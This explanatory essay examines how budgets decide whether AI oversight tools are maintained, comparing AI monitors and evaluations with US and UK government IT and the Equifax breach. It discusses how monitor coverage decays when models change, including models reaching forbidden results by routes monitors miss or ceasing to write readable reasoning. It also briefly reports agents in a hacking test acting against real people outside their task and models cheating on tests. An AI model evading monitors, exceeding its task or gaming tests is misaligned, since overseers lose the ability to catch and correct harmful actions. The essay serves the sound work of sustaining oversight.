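# How budgets decide whether AI oversight tools are kept working

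## What oversight tools need after they are built, and how budgets treat it

Oversight infrastructure is the software, data, hardware and staff that people use to monitor, evaluate and contain AI systems. AI companies build much of it for their own models, and governments, universities and non-profit groups build some too. It costs money to build and to maintain for as long as anyone relies on it. Planners easily overlook the maintenance cost because a tool can keep running without any error messages after it has lost most of its use.

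Some owners fund the tool as a project, with a fixed sum and an end date, and others fund it as a service that needs money every year. AI developers publish little about which they choose or what they spend, so most of the detailed evidence comes from older fields such as government IT and cybersecurity. The comparison is useful but rough, because AI models change faster than most of what older software has to keep up with.

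### Monitoring, evaluation and containment

Monitoring means checking what an AI system does while it is in use, by reading its outputs, actions or logs. For example, a shop might let an AI system answer customers' emails, while a second program reads each draft and holds back any that promises a refund the shop does not give. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the aim as telling whether a system is working as intended, which includes catching plain mistakes as well as actions nobody authorised. The monitor is now often a large language model itself, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It reads the actions of an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with tools such as a web browser), or the reasoning the agent writes down as it works, and it can block an action before it causes harm.

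Evaluation means testing an AI system for abilities or behaviour, usually before or between releases. For example, a teacher might give a new AI tutor 200 homework questions with known answers and count its errors before any pupil uses it. Governments run larger evaluations. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes two years of official tests of leading models in areas such as cyber security, biology and autonomous behaviour.

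Containment is the set of technical limits on what an AI system can reach. A programmer who wants an agent to tidy a folder can give it a copy of the folder on a machine with no internet connection, so that a bad command destroys only the copy. These limits need attention after they are set up. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people, well outside their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran, and committed several teams to the repair.

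For all such tools, the useful measure is coverage, the share of the relevant behaviour that a tool catches or checks. Coverage is hard to measure because the cases a monitor misses do not appear in its output. The AI Security Institute had this problem with a monitor that looks for AI models cheating in its tests. Staff revised the monitor several times to cut false alarms, then ran it on cheating that people had already found by hand to estimate how much it missed. They still treated its count as a minimum. Measuring coverage therefore costs money, and an owner who stops collecting new examples will not know the current coverage and may keep quoting the old figure.

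### Why a working tool stops working

Upkeep is the work of adapting a tool to changes in what it monitors and in the systems around it. It does not include routine operation, such as paying for electricity or restarting the server. Decay is the loss of usefulness from insufficient upkeep, even if the tool still runs.

The most direct cause of an oversight tool becoming less effective is a change in the AI model. A team tunes a monitor to the way one model phrases plans, the commands it tends to use and the mistakes it makes. The next model behaves differently, and may reach the same forbidden result by a route that the monitor misses because it never came up in the tuning examples. Evaluations can also become less informative, since a test that was hard for last year's model may be too easy to show the limits of this year's.

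Changes in the surrounding software can also break a monitor, even if the model is unchanged. A monitor depends on log files, network connections, access rights and other people's programs. If an engineer on another team renames a log field, the monitor may read an empty column and raise no alert. If the company gives its agents a new tool and nobody connects that tool's records to the monitor, the monitor will miss everything the agents do with it.

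Oversight tools also become harder to maintain when the people who understand them leave. Whoever set the monitor to raise an alarm at a score of 0.8 rather than 0.7 also knew which alarms were usually harmless, but little of this knowledge reaches the documentation. Their successors can keep the program running but hesitate to change it because they can't tell which oddities are deliberate. Staff turnover is the hardest of the three causes to measure, and it makes the other two worse because the people who leave are often the ones who could have fixed a broken log or retuned the monitor.

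None of this is unique to AI. Meir Lehman, a computer scientist who had studied successive releases of IBM's mainframe operating system OS/360, began to formulate his laws of software evolution in 1974 and gave a fuller account in *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (1980). He distinguished programs that solve a fixed mathematical problem, such as computing square roots, and can stay correct forever, from programs that do a job in the real world, such as running a payroll, which must change when tax law does. Under his first law, a real-world program must keep changing or become steadily less useful. Under the second, each change makes the program more complicated unless someone works to simplify it, so later changes cost more. A further law, on familiarity, is that the people who work on a system have to keep their mastery of it, and that fast growth erodes that mastery.

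Lehman at first based his "laws" on a few large commercial systems, so the word is a strong one. But the first law rests on little more than the observation that code doesn't update itself when the world changes, and it fits AI monitors closely. A monitor has to keep up with the model it watches, much as tax software has to keep up with tax law, and a developer may replace that model several times a year.

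Machine learning adds a difficulty that Lehman did not have to consider. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, describes it. Technical debt is programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now and create more work later. An engineer can often change one part of ordinary software and leave the rest alone, but Sculley's group argued that in a system that learns from data, changing anything changes everything, because the learned behaviour depends on all the inputs together. For example, if an input signal has a constant error, the model that uses it learns to compensate. When the signal's owners correct the error, the model's results get worse. Similarly, a threshold that people set by hand may no longer suit the model behind the score once that model learns from new data. An AI monitor that raises an alarm above a fixed score has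 this weakness. The paper catalogues engineering experience but does not measure rates of decay, so it explains why upkeep is necessary but not how much is enough.

### Two signs of decay

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions in more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it because older tests were no longer informative. Leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU, until then a standard test of general knowledge. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to the new test for a share of a $500,000 prize pool (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). The organisers tried each question on leading models and rejected any that the models could answer. About 13,000 questions remained after more than 70,000 attempts, and human reviewers cut these to the final 2,500.

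The best score on the full exam at its launch was 8%, by OpenAI's model o1. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a paper on another reasoning test, put the exam's top score at about 38% in February 2026. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, working with tools. The comparison is uneven because the 2025 figures came from models that answered a plain prompt, so some of the rise must be due to the tools. Even so, models have improved enough to shrink the gap between the best score and a perfect one from 92 percentage points to about 26 in under two years, on the same questions.

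The exam probably distinguished strong models best when they scored somewhere in the middle, since Phan and colleagues warn that small differences near zero mean little. It now separates them less well as their scores crowd towards the top, and if it follows MMLU, it will soon hardly separate them at all. Its builders thought a score above 50% by the end of 2025 was plausible. A test with such a short useful life needs a plan for its replacement from the start.

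The other sign is that many of the properties that allow a monitor to catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening, some of them faster than the AI Security Institute had expected. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) measured this using the institute's tests of leading models before release. The institute had warned of it in May in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a forecast that drew on 25 interviews with experts in companies, government, universities and non-profit groups.

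The finding is about models rather than budgets, and it does not show that a company neglected its monitors. If anything, it suggests that upkeep has a limit. When a model no longer writes down the reasoning that a monitor used to read, retuning the monitor cannot bring the text back, and the owner needs a different kind of monitor. The institute took a similar view of the wider field in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), writing that recent progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices that developers use to oversee their systems.

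### Project money, operating money and the accounts

Project funding pays for a defined piece of work with an end date. Most research grants and many internal company initiatives work this way. After the tool is delivered, the team disbands or moves to the next grant, and whoever wants the tool repaired must make a new case for funding. A funder renews operating funding each period to keep a service going, with no planned end, so someone is already responsible for repairs.

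Project funding suits work that ends, and it gives funders a natural moment to stop paying for something that failed. It works badly when a tool is still needed after it is finished. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a free Google tool that scores abusive text and closes at the end of 2026. The paper argues that grants run out before the need for maintenance does, and that a one-off project cannot pay for an instrument that someone must keep checking as language changes. In the worst case, the tool faces a funding cliff, a date on which all its money ends unless somebody acts.

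Operating funding does not guarantee upkeep either. It may cover only hosting and support, so the tool keeps running but deteriorates. The US government spends about four fifths of its IT money on running existing systems, yet many of them are badly out of date.

Accountants make a separate distinction between capital and operating expenses. A capital expense buys something that will be useful for years, so the company records an asset and charges part of the cost against each year's profit. The company deducts an operating expense in full from the current year's profit. The two distinctions overlap but are not the same. For instance, a company can pay for a three-month project entirely out of operating expense.

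ASC 350-40, a part of the US accounting code, covers software that an American company builds for its own use. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets US accounting standards, inherited a text written in 1998, when programmers mostly planned, built and operated software in that order. Under that text, as Deloitte summarises it, a company must begin to capitalise development costs (record them as an asset) once the preliminary stage of the project is complete. Programmers now plan, build and revise in short cycles, and companies found it hard to tell when one stage ended and the next began.

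FASB therefore removed the stages in September 2025. Under the new test, described in KPMG's *FASB issues ASU Accounting for internal-use software costs* (2025), a company starts to capitalise costs when management has authorised the project and committed the money, and when it is probable that the team will finish the software and the company will use it as intended. All earlier costs are ordinary expenses. Capitalising stops when the software is substantially complete and ready for use. The amendment becomes compulsory for financial years beginning after 15 December 2027, though companies may adopt it earlier.

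The amendment did not change how companies account for maintenance and training, which they must still charge to the year in which they pay for them. If a tool costs $1.5 million to build and should last three years, and the build qualifies as an asset, it lowers profit by $500,000 a year. Spending $1.5 million on maintenance lowers this year's profit by the full $1.5 million. Both use the same amount of cash, but a manager with an annual profit target has a reason to prefer the new build.

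It is unclear how strongly this bias towards building affects AI oversight. Under the amended rules, a company cannot capitalise a project's costs while the software has novel or unproven functions that the team has not yet made to work through coding and testing, or while its main requirements could still change substantially. Many AI monitors fit that description for most of their development. Separate rules treat software for a particular research project as a research expense. A developer may therefore have to expense both the building and the upkeep of a new monitor, in which case the accounts favour neither. Some later work can also be capitalised, because the rules allow it for an upgrade that gives existing software a new function. Updating a monitor to read a renamed log field is maintenance, since the monitor does the same job as before, but extending it to detect a new kind of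 action might count as an upgrade. The bias is likely to be strongest for mature, predictable tools, such as log storage systems, because nobody doubts that these projects will succeed.

### Computing power as a second budget

Oversight teams need computing power, or compute, as well as money. AI companies ration both between teams, and the chips that run a monitor could otherwise train a new model or serve customers. A safety team may have enough money for salaries but too little compute to run its tests. Some companies therefore discuss ring-fenced budgets, which set aside money or compute that teams may use only for a stated purpose.

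Running a monitor can be expensive. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 for every million tokens the model reads and $40 for every million it writes. A token is a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. At that price, a monitor that reads a billion tokens of agents' records a day costs $8,000 a day, or about $730,000 a quarter, not counting the verdicts it writes. A monitor that must decide before an action goes through may need the faster mode, which costs twice as much. A developer that runs its own model does not pay the list price, and a smaller model would be cheaper, though its coverage might be lower. The $730,000 pays only for running the monitor and does not include upkeep.

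Coverage can also fall for lack of compute, even when the tool itself works properly. Suppose a monitor has enough compute to read everything a company's agents do, and catches 95% of the bad actions. If the agents' workload doubles and the monitor's compute budget stays the same, it can read only half the records. Its coverage then drops to 47.5%, assuming the bad actions are spread evenly. Upkeep uses the same compute budget, because after each new model somebody has to rerun the monitor on known cases to find out what it misses.

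### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a company has a monitor that catches 95% of the harmful actions its AI agents attempt. The company releases a new model at the end of every quarter, and each release reduces the monitor's coverage by a tenth of its current level. Without upkeep, coverage after *n* releases is 95% × 0.9ⁿ. For $200,000 a quarter, a small team restores coverage to 95% after each release.

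| Quarter | Coverage without upkeep | Coverage with upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 95% |
| 2 | 85.5% | 95% |
| 3 | 77.0% | 95% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 95% |
| 5 | 62.3% | 95% |
| 6 | 56.1% | 95% |
| 7 | 50.5% | 95% |
| 8 | 45.4% | 95% |
| After the eighth release | 40.9% | 95% |

By the end of the two years, the neglected monitor catches about 41% of harmful actions, and its average over the eight quarters is about 68%. The company then spends $1.5 million on a rebuild that returns it to 95%. Upkeep over the same period would have cost $1.6 million, so the two plans look nearly equal in a budget, and both leave the company with an equally good monitor. But if the agents attempted 1,000 harmful actions a quarter, the maintained monitor would have missed 400 of the 8,000 and the neglected one about 2,590, so the extra $100,000 for upkeep would have caught nearly 2,200 more.

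The result depends heavily on how fast the monitor loses coverage. If it lost a fiftieth of its coverage with each release instead of a tenth, the neglected monitor would average about 89% and end near 81%. Spending $1.6 million on upkeep would then raise average coverage by only six percentage points, and a company might reasonably spend the money elsewhere. No published figure establishes the true rate for AI monitors, and it surely varies between releases.

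The example also assumes that upkeep prevents all of the loss, but the AI Security Institute's December results give some reason to doubt this. If the team could only halve the loss at each release, the monitor would average 80% over the two years and finish at 63%, and the company would still need the rebuild after paying for upkeep. The rebuild plan also depends on somebody noticing the decline and approving $1.5 million on schedule, and every quarter of delay takes another tenth off the monitor's performance. If newer models can do more damage than older ones, a miss would do the most harm when the neglected monitor is weakest.

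Periodic rebuilding is the better choice if rebuilding is cheap. At $300,000 a time, a company could rebuild every six months, average about 90%, and spend $1.2 million over the two years. AI may make rebuilding cheaper, since Anthropic reports that its new models helped its engineers finish software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, but the same help would make upkeep cheaper too. Rebuilding is also better when a change is so deep that repairs to the old design are wasted, as when models stop producing the written reasoning that a monitor reads. It also suits tools that are used only occasionally. A company that runs an evaluation only before major releases loses nothing if the test goes out of date between them, as long as it has the money and people to renew the test before the next model is ready.

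## US and UK government IT: money to run systems but not to renew them

Steady operating funding has not prevented decay in the US government's computer systems. Federal agencies spend more than $100 billion a year on IT and typically report that about 80% of it goes on operating and maintaining existing systems. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits this spending for Congress. GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025) lists the eleven systems most in need of modernisation. Eight use outdated programming languages, seven run with known security weaknesses, and four have hardware or software that the supplier no longer supports.

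An earlier audit, GAO's *Agencies Need to Develop Modernization Plans for Critical Legacy Systems* (2019), identified ten such systems. By February 2025 the agencies had modernised three of them. They expected to finish four more within a few years and two in five years or more, and the last had no completion date.

An agency runs a system by paying for electricity, licences, spare parts and people who fix faults. It renews the system by rewriting or replacing it, so that it meets present needs and ordinary programmers can change it. Renewal is a large, occasional form of upkeep, needed when small repairs are no longer enough. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, has a 51-year-old system with security weaknesses that it cannot fix without modernising the system, even if it pays the running costs in full every year.

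### How operating money keeps an old system in place

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending, has agencies sort their IT costs into two groups. "Operations and maintenance" keeps existing systems working. "Development, modernisation and enhancement" covers new systems and changes that substantially improve old ones. These budget categories only roughly match the accounting categories of operating and capital expenses.

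GAO's *Federal Agencies Need to Address Aging Legacy Systems* (2016) found that 5,233 of nearly 7,000 federal IT investments spent all their money on operations and maintenance in 2015. That group's share of the IT budget rose from 68% in 2010 to a planned 77% in 2017, while development spending fell by $7.3 billion. Part of the fall may reflect a change in reporting, because the Defense Department included classified spending in its 2010 figure but not in later ones.

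Once a system is built, it moves into the operations group, and its funding then tends to recur with few questions. OMB officials told GAO that agencies tend to label spending as operations because it then gets less oversight, needs less paperwork and is less likely to be lost. As a result, nobody regularly asks whether the agency should still be running the system in its current form.

An old system becomes more expensive to run as suppliers stop making parts and the programmers who know its languages retire. The Social Security Administration had to rehire retired staff to maintain its programs in COBOL, a business language introduced in 1959. If the total budget does not grow, rising running costs leave less for everything else. Suppose an agency has $100 million a year for IT and spends $70 million of it on running old systems. If that cost rises by 5% a year, it reaches about $89 million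 after five years, and the amount available for renewal falls from $30 million to about $11 million. GAO warned in 2019 that high maintenance costs could limit agencies' ability to modernise.

Renewing a system requires a new decision and separate funding. Officials have to write a plan that sets milestones, describes the work and explains what will happen to the old system. They also have to pay for both systems until the new one can take over. Kevin Walsh, a director for IT at GAO, the US audit office, warned in its podcast *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025) that an agency with no plan for switching off the old system may end up maintaining both.

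Congress created a separate fund to address this problem in 2017, the Technology Modernization Fund. GAO's *Critical Actions Needed to Urgently Address IT Acquisition and Management Challenges* (2025) explains that agencies submit proposals and a board recommends which to fund, then monitors the work. In about its first year, the board approved seven projects at five agencies. The housing department received $20 million for one of them, to modernise a mainframe and five COBOL programs. The department was already paying to run the mainframe, but according to the board, it could not have started the modernisation for several years without this money.

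A renewal proposal also competes with other work for money and skilled people, and Walsh named shortages of both as common reasons for delay. If the proposal loses, the agency runs the old system for another year and tries again later, when the system is older and costs more.

US agencies face little outside pressure to modernise their systems. In 2016 OMB drafted guidance that would have required them to identify and prioritise the systems that needed modernising, but it never finalised it. Because the guidance was still not final in 2025, GAO asked Congress to consider requiring modernisation plans by law. Congress had not done so by August of that year.

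### A patient record system and an Air Force system

In 2019 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) was running a 50-year-old system that it had no documented plan to modernise, though it rated both the system's importance and its security risk as high. The auditors withhold system names for security reasons, but Health Data Management's *GAO contends HHS legacy system in dire need of modernization* reported that the Indian Health Service, a part of the department, used it for patients' clinical, administrative and financial records. The department had replaced hardware at various dates and could not tell the auditors how old the oldest piece was.

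The 2025 list includes a 55-year-old HHS system that is almost certainly one GAO also flagged in 2019. Its hardware and software were supported, but its code was still in an old language. By then the department had a modernisation plan, but it only partly covered each of the three points that auditors check: milestones, a description of the work, and the fate of the old system. Work had reportedly begun anyway. According to FedScoop's *The GAO flagged 10 ‘critical’ legacy IT systems*, the department's completion date was a decade away, when the system will be about 65 years old.

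The ten legacy systems listed in 2019 together cost about $337 million a year to run. That total is slightly too high, because Social Security could not separate its system's cost from that of some other mainframes. One of the ten, an Air Force system that supports the wartime readiness of aircraft, ran COBOL on another agency's mainframe and had too few people able to maintain it. The Air Force expected its annual cost to rise from $21.8 million in 2018 to $35 million in 2020, an increase of about 60%, according to Nextgov's *10 Government Legacy Systems Cost Taxpayers $337 Million Every Year* (2019).

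The Air Force, however, had a complete plan in 2019 and had already awarded a contract to move the system to the cloud and update the code in stages. The Defense Department is one of the three agencies that had finished by 2025. Comparing the plans that GAO examined in 2019 with the completions that FedScoop reported gives this result for all ten systems:

| Plan in 2019 | Agencies | Modernised by February 2025 |
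|---|---|---|
| Complete | Defense, Interior | 1 of 2 (Defense) |
| Incomplete | Homeland Security, Treasury, Office of Personnel Management, Small Business Administration, Social Security | 2 of 5 (Personnel Management, Small Business) |
| None | Education, HHS, Transportation | 0 of 3 |

Ten systems are too few to prove much. A written plan may also only show that an agency already had the money and staff to finish renewing its system. But the agencies were paying to run all ten systems in 2019, so operating money cannot explain why they renewed some and not others.

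### Britain: repair money that goes elsewhere

The *State of digital government review* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), concludes that spending is biased towards new programmes and that operating and maintaining existing systems gets too little priority. The review covers 120 public organisations and the views of more than 500 of their leaders.

Half of the respondents said that money for repairing old systems frequently went to other work. Managers at the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency delayed repairs to a vehicle system in the government's highest risk class because they needed the money for an urgent change in the law. A senior leader in the health service described one to three rounds of reprioritisation a year and said that "they always end up deprioritising the 'fix the stack' work". Of the old systems in the highest risk class, 28%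 had no money for repairs. The survey answers alone would be weak evidence, because people who run IT have an interest in saying that it needs more money, but the licensing agency's delay is stronger evidence.

American agencies prefer to label spending as operations because that is safer, but many British officials told DSIT that capital money is easier to get. Less than half of the new digital spending that the British government reviewed in 2020 and 2021 was operating money. Old systems went without renewal in both countries, so having a secure claim to renewal money seems to matter more than which kind of money is easier to get.

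Operating money in the UK government is not secure either. HM Treasury's *Performance Review of Digital Spend* (2025) found that the business case for a new service does not always include the cost of running it. Even when it does, departments often see that money as something they can cut during the year for short-term savings. They also frequently postpone improvements to existing services.

After the 2025 spending review, the Treasury and the Government Digital Service (GDS) ring-fenced money for important cyber security and legacy programmes and began working on ways to stop departments from diverting it (PublicTechnology, *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding*, 2025). The target date for tracking this money slipped from January to May 2026. The government also postponed to June 2026 a method for measuring what old systems cost and what it costs to leave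 them as they are. A ring-fence can prevent transfers like the one at the licensing agency, but it does not ensure that the reserved sum is large enough, which is hard to judge without measuring those costs.

### Whether standing teams do better

The Treasury wants to test a more basic change, combining the money for running a service with the money for changing it. A standing product team does both jobs, so it can make small improvements without writing a new business case. It also stays with the service when a project team would move on, which keeps people who understand the system working on it. Officials told the Treasury that when improvement money is tied to specific programmes, expertise is lost as people change roles. A standing team could keep receiving money after it stops being useful, so the Treasury's design releases funds in stages, after regular performance reviews.

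The evidence behind the proposal is weak. The review team had 18 survey responses, 35 workshop participants from about a dozen organisations, and 21 interviews, which is enough to collect complaints and ideas but not to measure an effect. The team's examples are success stories. GOV.UK Notify, a government messaging service with continuous funding, adapted quickly during the pandemic, and the reviewers report that this cost less than an earlier plan to hire a supplier for an emergency alert system. The Australian state of New South Wales moved from funding multi-year projects to funding lasting teams. Lloyds Banking Group replaced about 4,000 projects a year with ten streams of work and reported faster delivery and lower costs.

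None of these accounts has a comparison group. Lloyds changed its structure, methods and way of setting priorities at the same time as its funding, so nobody can tell how much the funding contributed. The examples are also mostly about how fast an organisation delivers new things, but for oversight tools the question is how quickly existing ones decay. A proper test would follow similar systems under both kinds of funding for several years and record their faults, security weaknesses and costs.

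Pilots of the new funding models began in September 2025 with departments including DSIT, the health service and the tax authority. GDS's *Changing how we fund digital work* schedules collecting evidence on their benefits for December 2026 and adjusting the models for March 2027. GDS expects the evidence to build confidence in the new approach, so the evidence may be less useful as a neutral test. It will also cover little more than a year, which is a short time for judging decay in systems that last for decades.

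### A large operating share may only mean a large estate

The 80% figure does not by itself prove neglect, because a government that has finished building its systems should spend most of its IT money on running them. Agency officials gave GAO this explanation in 2016, when several major systems had recently moved from development into use. The Department of Homeland Security, founded in 2002, spent heavily on development while it was setting itself up and more on operations later. One of the operations investments that the auditors listed as risky, a set of towers for the border agency, had no replacement plan because it had only come into use in October 2015. The largest item in the operating total was $4.4 billion for the federal share of the states' Medicaid systems, which HHS says it does not manage.

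The way agencies report and label spending also makes the figure less certain. Officials attributed some of the apparent increase to better reporting. And if agencies label spending as operations whenever they are in doubt, the operating total probably includes some renewal work.

Well-run organisations spend a lot on operations too. DSIT found that upkeep, which it defines as running costs plus technical debt, takes 70% to 85% of IT spending in some large British public bodies, against 67% to 70% in heavily regulated private industries and about 60% among digital leaders. If the American figure of 80% is roughly comparable, it is fairly high but not extraordinary. Renewal is also not always worth the money. The Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that modernising some of its systems would cost more than maintaining them.

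The stronger evidence of decay comes from individual systems, where auditors have found unsupported parts, known security holes and breakdowns. In June 2015 a hardware failure in the State Department's old consular systems stopped visa processing for 13 days and left a backlog of 650,000 visas. But the systems in these audits are not typical. For the 2025 report, GAO asked 24 agencies to each name the three systems that most needed modernising, then chose the worst of the 69 they named. In 2019 the agencies also supplied 94 examples of modernisations they considered successful.

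The audits show that a system can decay for decades while its owner pays the running costs, but they don't show how often this happens. The closest figure to a general rate is the British estimate that about 28% of central government systems are legacy. That is an average of answers ranging from 10% to 60%, and around 15% of respondents could not give an estimate.

### An AI monitor that runs but is never retuned

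The closest parallel to an AI monitor in these audits is the Department of Commerce's cyber security monitoring. In 2015 the department's chief information officer rated it a moderate risk. The department had general plans to update its monitoring but gave GAO no specific activities or dates. It had also skipped the yearly analysis OMB requires of whether a system still meets its users' needs. An official said staff reviewed the previous month's activities instead, but GAO replied that this left out key parts of the analysis. GAO did not report that the monitoring had missed any attacks, though a review of monthly activities would have been a poor way to detect such failures.

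An AI company could easily fund a monitor in the same way. Its operating budget would pay for servers, computing power and an engineer on call, and a manager could confirm each month that the monitor had run without interruption and read every record. Retuning the monitor for a new model requires more, such as fresh examples of bad behaviour, people to label them and computing power for tests. If the operating budget leaves these out, someone has to propose a separate project. That project would compete with work on the next release, and it would not seem urgent because the monthly checks would show the monitor running normally.

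A loss of coverage in an AI monitor can be harder to notice than a payroll failure. Staff complain when their payslips are wrong, but a monitor that has lost coverage produces fewer alarms, which can be mistaken for a sign that there are fewer problems.

AI companies also have much less time than government departments. HHS took about six years to get from no plan to a partial one. In the invented example from the previous section, a monitor lost a tenth of its coverage with each quarterly release. At that rate, a monitor that initially caught 95% of harmful actions would catch less than 8% after six years. Even a much slower loss would matter over six years.

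The comparison is too gloomy in one respect, because retuning a monitor is far easier than what HHS has to do, which is move live medical records into new software without interrupting anyone's care. Retuning is probably small and regular enough to fit into an operating budget, if the company includes it from the start. Estonian officials do something similar with government software, according to HM Treasury. When they plan the original investment, they estimate maintenance over the system's five-year life, at 20% of the capital cost.

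An AI company could go further and define the service it pays for by coverage rather than running time. The budget would then include a test on known cases after every model release, and enough staff and compute to retune the monitor until it passed. If a new model made the monitor's whole design obsolete, the company would be in the same position as HHS was. The tool would still run, but the budget would cover only running it, and the company would have to make a separate case for replacing it.

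## Equifax: a security monitor that stopped seeing traffic and was not repaired

Equifax had a security monitor that needed only a new digital certificate, but the company didn't install one for about a year or longer. Equifax is one of the three large American credit bureaus, which collect records of people's debts and payments and sell reports on them to lenders. Between May and July 2017, attackers took personal data on at least 145.5 million people in the United States and nearly a million elsewhere. The monitor was meant to check network traffic for attacks, but the attackers' traffic passed through it uninspected.

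GAO's *Data Protection* (2018) describes the technical failure. It relies on documents and interviews from Equifax and on the work of the company's security consultant. GAO did not test Equifax's security itself.

### How the device stopped inspecting traffic

Most web traffic is encrypted, or scrambled so that anyone who intercepts it can't read it. This protects customers but also hides attackers, so companies install devices that decrypt traffic, check it for signs of an attack and send it on. Equifax's device needed a valid digital certificate, an electronic token that proves a server's identity and expires on a fixed date. When the certificate expired and nobody replaced it, encrypted traffic went through unchecked.

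Engineers call this failing open. A device that fails closed blocks whatever it cannot inspect. If Equifax's device had failed closed, the website behind it would have stopped working and customers would probably have complained the same day. Companies often prefer monitors that fail open because an outage immediately costs them money, but a fault in such a monitor inconveniences nobody and can last a long time.

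The website was a portal where people could dispute errors in their credit reports. It ran on Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building web applications. On 8 March 2017 the US government's computer emergency team warned of a flaw in Struts that let outsiders run commands. Two days later, unknown people scanned Equifax's systems, found the flaw in the portal and confirmed they could use it. Equifax had sent the warning to its system administrators, but the mailing list was out of date and the people responsible for the portal never got it. The company's own scan a week later missed the flaw.

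The theft began on 13 May. The attackers sent their commands through the portal's existing encrypted connections, where they blended in with ordinary traffic. They found unencrypted usernames and passwords stored there and used them to get from the portal's three databases into 48 others. They ran about 9,000 queries and removed the results in small pieces over about 76 days.

On 29 July an administrator doing routine checks found the fault and installed a new certificate. Once inspection resumed, the administrator recognised commands that were not part of normal operations. Equifax blocked several of the internet addresses they came from, saw more suspicious activity the next day and took the portal offline. This is good evidence that the device could have detected the attack much earlier. Earlier detection might have cut the theft from weeks to days, though it would not have kept the attackers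 out, since they entered through the Struts flaw.

Official accounts differ on how long the device was out of action. According to GAO, the certificate had expired about ten months before the breach. *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), which presents an investigation by the House Oversight Committee's Republican staff, reports a lapse of 19 months. Part of the gap may come from counting to different dates, but adding the 76 days of the attack to GAO's figure gives only about twelve and a half months, still half a year less than the committee's. GAO's figure implies that the certificate expired in mid-2016, and the committee's that it expired around the start of that year.

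The committee's staff had more evidence, including over 122,000 pages of documents and interviews with three former Equifax employees. But according to SiliconANGLE (2018), Equifax said it disagreed with many of the staff's factual findings and had too little time to review the report before publication. Whichever figure is correct, the device inspected no encrypted traffic while the attackers were taking data.

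### Nobody had the job of renewing certificates

Equifax had let more than 300 security certificates expire, according to the House Oversight Committee, including 79 for monitoring business-critical parts of its network. So many lapses suggest that the company lacked a working process for renewing certificates, not that someone forgot one date.

An Equifax employee described the problem in much the same way. *Equifax and cybersecurity*, a trade article for people who manage companies' software and equipment, quotes the employee as saying the company needed to "define who owns SSL" maintenance and create a process for updating certificates. (SSL is an old name for the encryption that websites use.) The House investigators concluded that if Equifax had defined roles for managing certificates, the device would have had a valid one when the intrusion began. The article also reports that software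 asset managers gave mixed answers when asked whether their profession should be involved in this work.

Responsibility was also unclear higher up. The chief security officer reported to the company's chief lawyer, while the chief information officer ran the computer systems. The investigators found no clear lines of authority in IT management, which left a gap between writing a security policy and carrying it out.

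Maintenance would have addressed only some of the weaknesses that Equifax officials identified to GAO. The expired certificate and the outdated mailing list had presumably worked once, then stopped working as dates passed and staff changed. The missing barriers between databases and the lack of a limit on how many queries a user could run were design flaws. A larger budget for maintaining existing tools would not have fixed them unless someone had also decided to rebuild the network. The officials did not name a shortage of money or staff as a cause.

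### What Equifax was spending

Richard Smith, who had just stepped down as Equifax's chief executive, denied that money was the problem. "It was not a financial constraint, by any means," he told the Senate Banking Committee in October 2017. In the transcript, *Senate Hearing 115-129*, he estimated that the company had spent nearly $250 million on cyber security over three years. That was about 12% of its IT spending, which he compared with an IBM benchmark of 10% to 14% for financial companies. He conceded that Equifax could have spent the money differently.

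Smith had a reason to say this, because Senator Sherrod Brown had just asked him whether Equifax should have spent more on protecting data and less on his pay, which Brown put at about $69 million since 2016. The benchmark is also a weak defence because it measures how much companies spend, not what they get for it. Equifax could have been in the middle of the range while spending nearly everything on new equipment and too little on maintaining it.

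The breach cost far more than a few years of maintenance would have. The FTC (2019), the US consumer protection regulator, announced a settlement of at least $575 million and possibly up to $700 million. Equifax also had to spend at least $1 billion on security over the following five years. Spread evenly, that is $200 million a year, or about 2.4 times what Smith said it had been spending. This requirement reflects what the parties to the settlement thought was needed after the breach, but it doesn't show that spending an extra $117 million a year beforehand would have led anyone to renew the certificate.

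### The Gordon-Loeb model of security spending

Economists have a standard model of how much a company should spend on security. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, accounting professors at the University of Maryland, published it in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). A company has a set of information to protect. With no further spending, an attack succeeds with probability *v* and costs the company *L*. If the company spends *z*, the probability falls to *S(z, v)*. The expected net benefit of the spending is

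[*v* − *S(z, v)*] × *L* − *z*

The company should keep spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

Gordon and Loeb assume that information with no vulnerability needs no protection, and that spending nothing leaves the risk at its original level, *v*. Each additional dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, but enough dollars bring it close to zero. They also assume the company is risk-neutral, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $100 million the same as a certain loss of $1 million. They exclude catastrophic losses, for which risk neutrality would be unrealistic.

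They chose specific formulas for *S* to get numbers. A simple version of one is *S* = *v* / (*az* + 1), where *a* measures how well the spending works. Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of succeeding without any spending, a successful attack would cost $8 million, and *a* is 4 when spending is counted in millions. The best amount to spend is then $750,000, which lowers the chance of a successful attack to 12.5% and the expected loss from $4 million to $1 million, for a net gain of $2.25 million.

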